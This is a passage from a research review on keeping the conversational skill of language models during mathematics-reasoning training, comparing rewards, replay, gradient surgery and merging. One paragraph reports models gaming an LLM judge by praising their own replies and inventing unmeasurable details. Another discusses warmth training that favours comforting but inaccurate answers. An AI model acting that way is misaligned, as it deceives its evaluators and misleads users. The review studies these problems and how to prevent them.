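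## Can conversation be preserved, and at what cost?

In small models, the most reliable way to preserve conversation has been to train on it directly, using everyday requests and a reward suited to them. This usually lowers mathematics scores by a few points at most, but the model can get much worse at following precise instructions if the training doesn't reward that too. Merging a trained model with an earlier checkpoint, which needs no further training, has worked less well.

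### Rewarding the reply after the reasoning

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models in two steps to reason before answering everyday requests. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 prompts, each paired with a reply and simulated reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests, with eight attempts at each. The reward model scored only the replies, so the models could reason in whatever way led to better ones.

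| Model | Chat average | Creative writing | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.1 | 55.0 | 45.2 | 75.6 |
| After SFT | 19.4 | 78.7 | 40.6 | 72.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 84.3 | 45.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.1 | 49.8 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 71.0 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 75.6 | 65.0 | 60.1 |

Most of the improvement in writing came from imitating Gemini, while most of the improvement in chat came from reinforcement learning. LLM judges scored both, so some of the gain may reflect the judges' preferences.

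The Llama model ended with the same mathematics score it started with, but the Qwen model lost almost 10 points. All of that loss occurred during SFT, and reinforcement learning recovered a little of it, so rewarding conversation did not cause the loss. A version of the Qwen model trained without reasoning finished at 65.8, so learning to reason about everyday requests did not cause it either. Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that examples closer to the model's own way of writing might have done less harm.

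The larger decline was in following precise instructions. The Llama model's IFEval score fell by 18.5 points, mostly during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a reply obeys a rule such as "do not use commas". Adding constraints that a program can check to the training, as Ren, He and colleagues did, might prevent the drop.

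The researchers also applied their method to OpenThinker2-7B, a Qwen model already trained to reason about mathematics. Its average over four chat and writing tests rose only from 37.4 to 40.5, while the Qwen assistant in the table finished at 48.3. Adding conversation training after mathematics training may therefore achieve less than adding it to an ordinary assistant, although one model is not much evidence.

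### Keeping open-ended requests in the mix

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving open-ended requests out of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an assistant that answers questions about images, on five kinds of task, including reading charts, solving science problems and locating objects. The table shows the model's average score on three tests of chat and instruction following.

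| Training | Chat and instruction following |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| Five kinds of task, without open-ended requests | 26.8 |
| The same, with guidance in the system prompt and a separate format for short answers | 47.7 |
| The same, with open-ended requests and suitable rewards | 70.6 |

The fall to 26.8 is a loss in the strict sense, and a severe one. The model had learned to answer everything tersely, as expected under the damage view when rewards cover only short, checkable answers. Clearer guidance about format recovered more than half of the loss, but the model exceeded its starting score only when training included open-ended requests.

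Adding the requests was not enough. When Sarch and colleagues used a mathematics checker to score all six kinds of task, the model's chat score was 34.3. It was 70.6 when they used a different reward for each kind of answer, with a program checking explicit constraints and an LLM judge scoring open-ended replies. The choice of reward hardly affected science and mathematics, where the model scored 46.1 with the mathematics checker and 46.7 with the varied rewards.

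A model trained on the full mix did only slightly worse on science and mathematics than one trained on an older dataset that concentrated on those subjects, scoring 45.3 compared with 47.0. Both had started at 41.0. Training only on open-ended requests did much more harm, lowering scores in every other category by 2.1 to 7.7 points. Dividing the same number of examples among all six categories improved scores in every one.

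In early runs, the model learned to game the judge by praising its own replies, with remarks such as "This satisfies all requirements", and by inventing details that seemed thorough, such as a "15px vertical gap" that nobody could measure from a screenshot. Sarch and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest score to any reply that evaluated itself, and they report that this was enough to stop the gaming.

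A judge can still have biases that such a rule does not cover. Models from the same family judged replies both in training and in the final tests, which could inflate the gains. The method also failed to preserve chat performance in one model that already reasoned at length. After training on the full mix, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score on MM-MTBench, a chat test about images, fell from 77.8 to 71.4, while the score of the ordinary assistant from the same family rose from 74.4 to 81.0. Developers should therefore test the method on their own model, since an average over several models can hide a failure.

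### Replaying general data

Another approach is to keep training the model on old skills while it learns new ones. Ouyang and colleagues did this by mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, also adjust how much each skill counts as training proceeds.

Their method, RECAP, tracks a loss for each training objective, where a lower loss means better performance. (This is the technical meaning of "loss", not the decline in ability discussed elsewhere.) At each step, it calculates a priority score and turns the scores into weights:

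priority = (earlier average loss ÷ recent average loss) + instability

weight = number of objectives × exp(priority ÷ 5) ÷ sum of exp(priority ÷ 5) over all objectives

Suppose the model has mastered the required answer format, so the loss for the format objective is steady and its priority is 1. The model's accuracy has stopped improving on average but still fluctuates, with an instability of 0.3, so the accuracy objective has a priority of 1.3. With only these two objectives, the weights are about 0.97 for format and 1.03 for accuracy.

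Phan and colleagues tested this on an image-and-text model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Locating objects (LISA) | Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Replay, fixed weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Replay, fixed weights and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
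| Replay, adjusted weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 34.2 |

Replay with fixed weights prevented the loss in the ability to locate objects, but reduced the gain in reasoning. Adjusting the weights seems to have avoided that reduction entirely. A KL penalty lowered reasoning scores more than replay with fixed weights did, and had little other effect.

That gain of almost 5 points on MathVerse is surprisingly large for weights that differ by only a few per cent, though the differences may have been larger early in training, when some objectives improved much faster than others. Repeated runs would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

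The formula can also fail to protect a skill that is getting worse. The skill's recent loss is higher than its earlier loss, so the first part of its priority falls below 1, and RECAP will give it less weight unless it is also very unstable.

None of these tests measured conversation, and training on reasoning alone lowered only two of the nine scores that Phan and colleagues report for this model. A developer could use the same approach to replay everyday conversations during mathematics training, but would still need a good way to score them.

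### Removing conflicts between updates

Training a model on both mathematics and chat can fail because an update that improves one makes the other worse. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured these conflicts and tried to remove them in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. A gradient is the direction of change in a model's weights that improves performance fastest. Two gradients conflict if the products of their matching entries add up to a negative number.

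Imagine a model with only two weights. The best update for chat is (+4, 0), and the best for mathematics is (−1, +1). Multiplying and adding gives 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, so they conflict. Gradient surgery removes from each update the part that works against the other:

- Chat: (4, 0) − (−4 ÷ 2) × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)
- Mathematics: (−1, 1) − (−4 ÷ 16) × (4, 0) = (0, 1)

The divisors are the squared lengths of the updates, 2 for mathematics and 16 for chat. The same multiplication approximates the combined update's effect on each skill.

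| Combined update | Effect on chat | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum: (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| After surgery: (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |

The simple sum improves chat at the expense of mathematics. After surgery both improve, but chat improves less than it would have.

A real model has billions of weights, and a conflict may affect only some of them. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the calculation separately to each part of the model, such as the attention weights in one layer. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with an answer checker and on chat with a reward model:

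| Training | Mathematics average | Chat average |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixed, surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Mixed, surgery on each part | 60.0 | 50.6 |

With surgery on each part, the model slightly outperformed the chat specialist at chat and scored within about 2 points of a mathematics specialist at mathematics. However, most of its lead over ordinary mixing came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3, while WildBench and creative writing scores rose by only 1.2 and 3.5 points. Overall, surgery on each part was barely better than surgery on the whole model.

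Training in sequence provides some of the strongest evidence that mathematics training can erase conversational ability. A Llama model trained only on chat averaged 29.2 on the chat tests, but one then trained on mathematics averaged −0.1. (WildBench scores can be negative.) The Qwen model lost much less, as in Yin and colleagues' similar experiment. These were base models that had learned to chat during a short round of reinforcement learning, so their conversational ability may have been easier to erase than a finished assistant's.

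Putting chat training last did not fully solve the problem. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training made the model's word choices more predictable, so it had fewer kinds of reply to try when chat training began. A developer who waits until the end to fix the model's tone may therefore gain less than if the same training had come earlier.

### Merging models

Merging takes little compute because it combines the weights of finished models without further training. In the simplest version, the developer averages a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. If a weight was 0.2 before reasoning training and 0.6 after it, a merge that is one quarter the earlier checkpoint and three quarters the later model sets the weight to 0.5. Developers hope to undo some of the forgetting while keeping most of the new skill.

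Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with their earlier checkpoints but could not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker, which had less reasoning training than OpenThinker3, improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints had diverged too much, and that merging more than two might work better.

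A more promising version merges specialists trained from the same starting model. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged them in pairs. With TIES, a method that discards less important weight changes before merging, SFT specialists lost 19% of their performance on average, while specialists trained by reinforcement learning lost 7%. The instruction-following score fell from 63.9 to 47.5 for the SFT specialists but stayed at 90.0 for those trained by reinforcement learning.

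Reinforcement learning changes the weights less than SFT does, so the specialists' changes are less likely to conflict when merged. In the mathematics specialists, 25% of the weights changed by more than a tiny threshold after reinforcement learning, compared with 80% after SFT. The merging method still matters a great deal. With simple averaging, specialists trained by reinforcement learning lost 17%, not much less than the 22% lost by SFT specialists.

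All five of those skills have answers that a program can check, so the study does not show whether merging would preserve conversational ability. Cai and colleagues tested simple averaging of trained models as one comparison, and it preserved mathematics but not chat. The merged Qwen model averaged 59.6 in mathematics but scored only 12.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.2 for the chat specialist. A method such as TIES might do better, but it would need to be tested with a chat specialist.

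### Does conversational training harm reasoning?

The remedies so far have done little harm to reasoning when the training also included reasoning problems. However, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the large Chinese developer Alibaba, reports that performance in thinking mode on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell during the last two stages of training. The first of these stages taught the model to answer with or without thinking, and the second used reinforcement learning on a broad range of general tasks. The developers accepted the lower scores to make the model more versatile.

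They suspect that the broader training weakened the model's ability to solve hard problems. That is plausible, but the same stages also taught the model to switch between two ways of answering, which could have had the same effect. The general training also covered skills other than conversation, such as tool use. The decline therefore shows that a general-purpose model can be slightly worse at hard problems than a specialist, but it doesn't show that making the model pleasant to talk to caused the difference.

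Training models to be warmer can also raise their error rates (Ibrahim et al., 2025). This matters more to most users than a lower competition score, because someone who is upset may be less likely to question a kind but wrong answer.

A reward for warmth alone doesn't measure accuracy, just as a reward for correct answers alone doesn't measure warmth. Suppose a grieving user writes that antibiotics would have cured their father's flu. One reply agrees and offers comfort. Another offers comfort and gently explains that antibiotics don't work against viruses. With a reward for warmth alone, the correct reply has no advantage, and it may score lower if the judge finds any disagreement cold. The developer could instead reward warmth only in accurate replies, much as Damani and colleagues rewarded human-like style only in answers that passed a check. This would stop the training from favouring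 comforting mistakes, but it would not guarantee accuracy, since somebody still has to check the facts.

### Which problem each remedy addresses

The right remedy depends on whether the model has lost an ability, never developed it fully, or merely fails to show it by default.

Replay and gradient surgery mainly prevent a loss during training. Merging with an earlier checkpoint is meant to reverse a loss afterwards, but it has the weakest results. Rewarding conversation mostly addresses forgone gain, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments with ordinary assistants, though it also prevented a loss in the image-and-text models. Correcting suppression may need no new training, since a single instruction restored much of GPT-5's restraint in giving advice. A developer who wants that restraint by default could train the model on the replies it gives with the instruction, which should be close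 to what it can already write.

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest, in Ren, Lu and colleagues' study of merging, had 24 billion. Merging did less harm in the larger models, which is encouraging. After a TIES merge, the 24-billion-parameter instruction-following specialist trained by reinforcement learning lost nothing, while the 3-billion-parameter one lost 4.6%. But this trend comes from three models and one checkable skill, and frontier models also go through much longer reasoning training.

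The best large-scale evidence supports rewarding conversation directly. DeepSeek-R1's chat scores rose sharply in its final stage of training and its AIME score did not fall, whereas Qwen3's AIME score fell after its general training. The two training recipes differed in many ways, so any loss in reasoning probably depends on details such as how many reasoning problems remain in the training mix. To measure that loss, a developer would have to give a second copy of the same model an equal amount of extra training on mathematics alone, then compare the two copies on reasoning and conversation.
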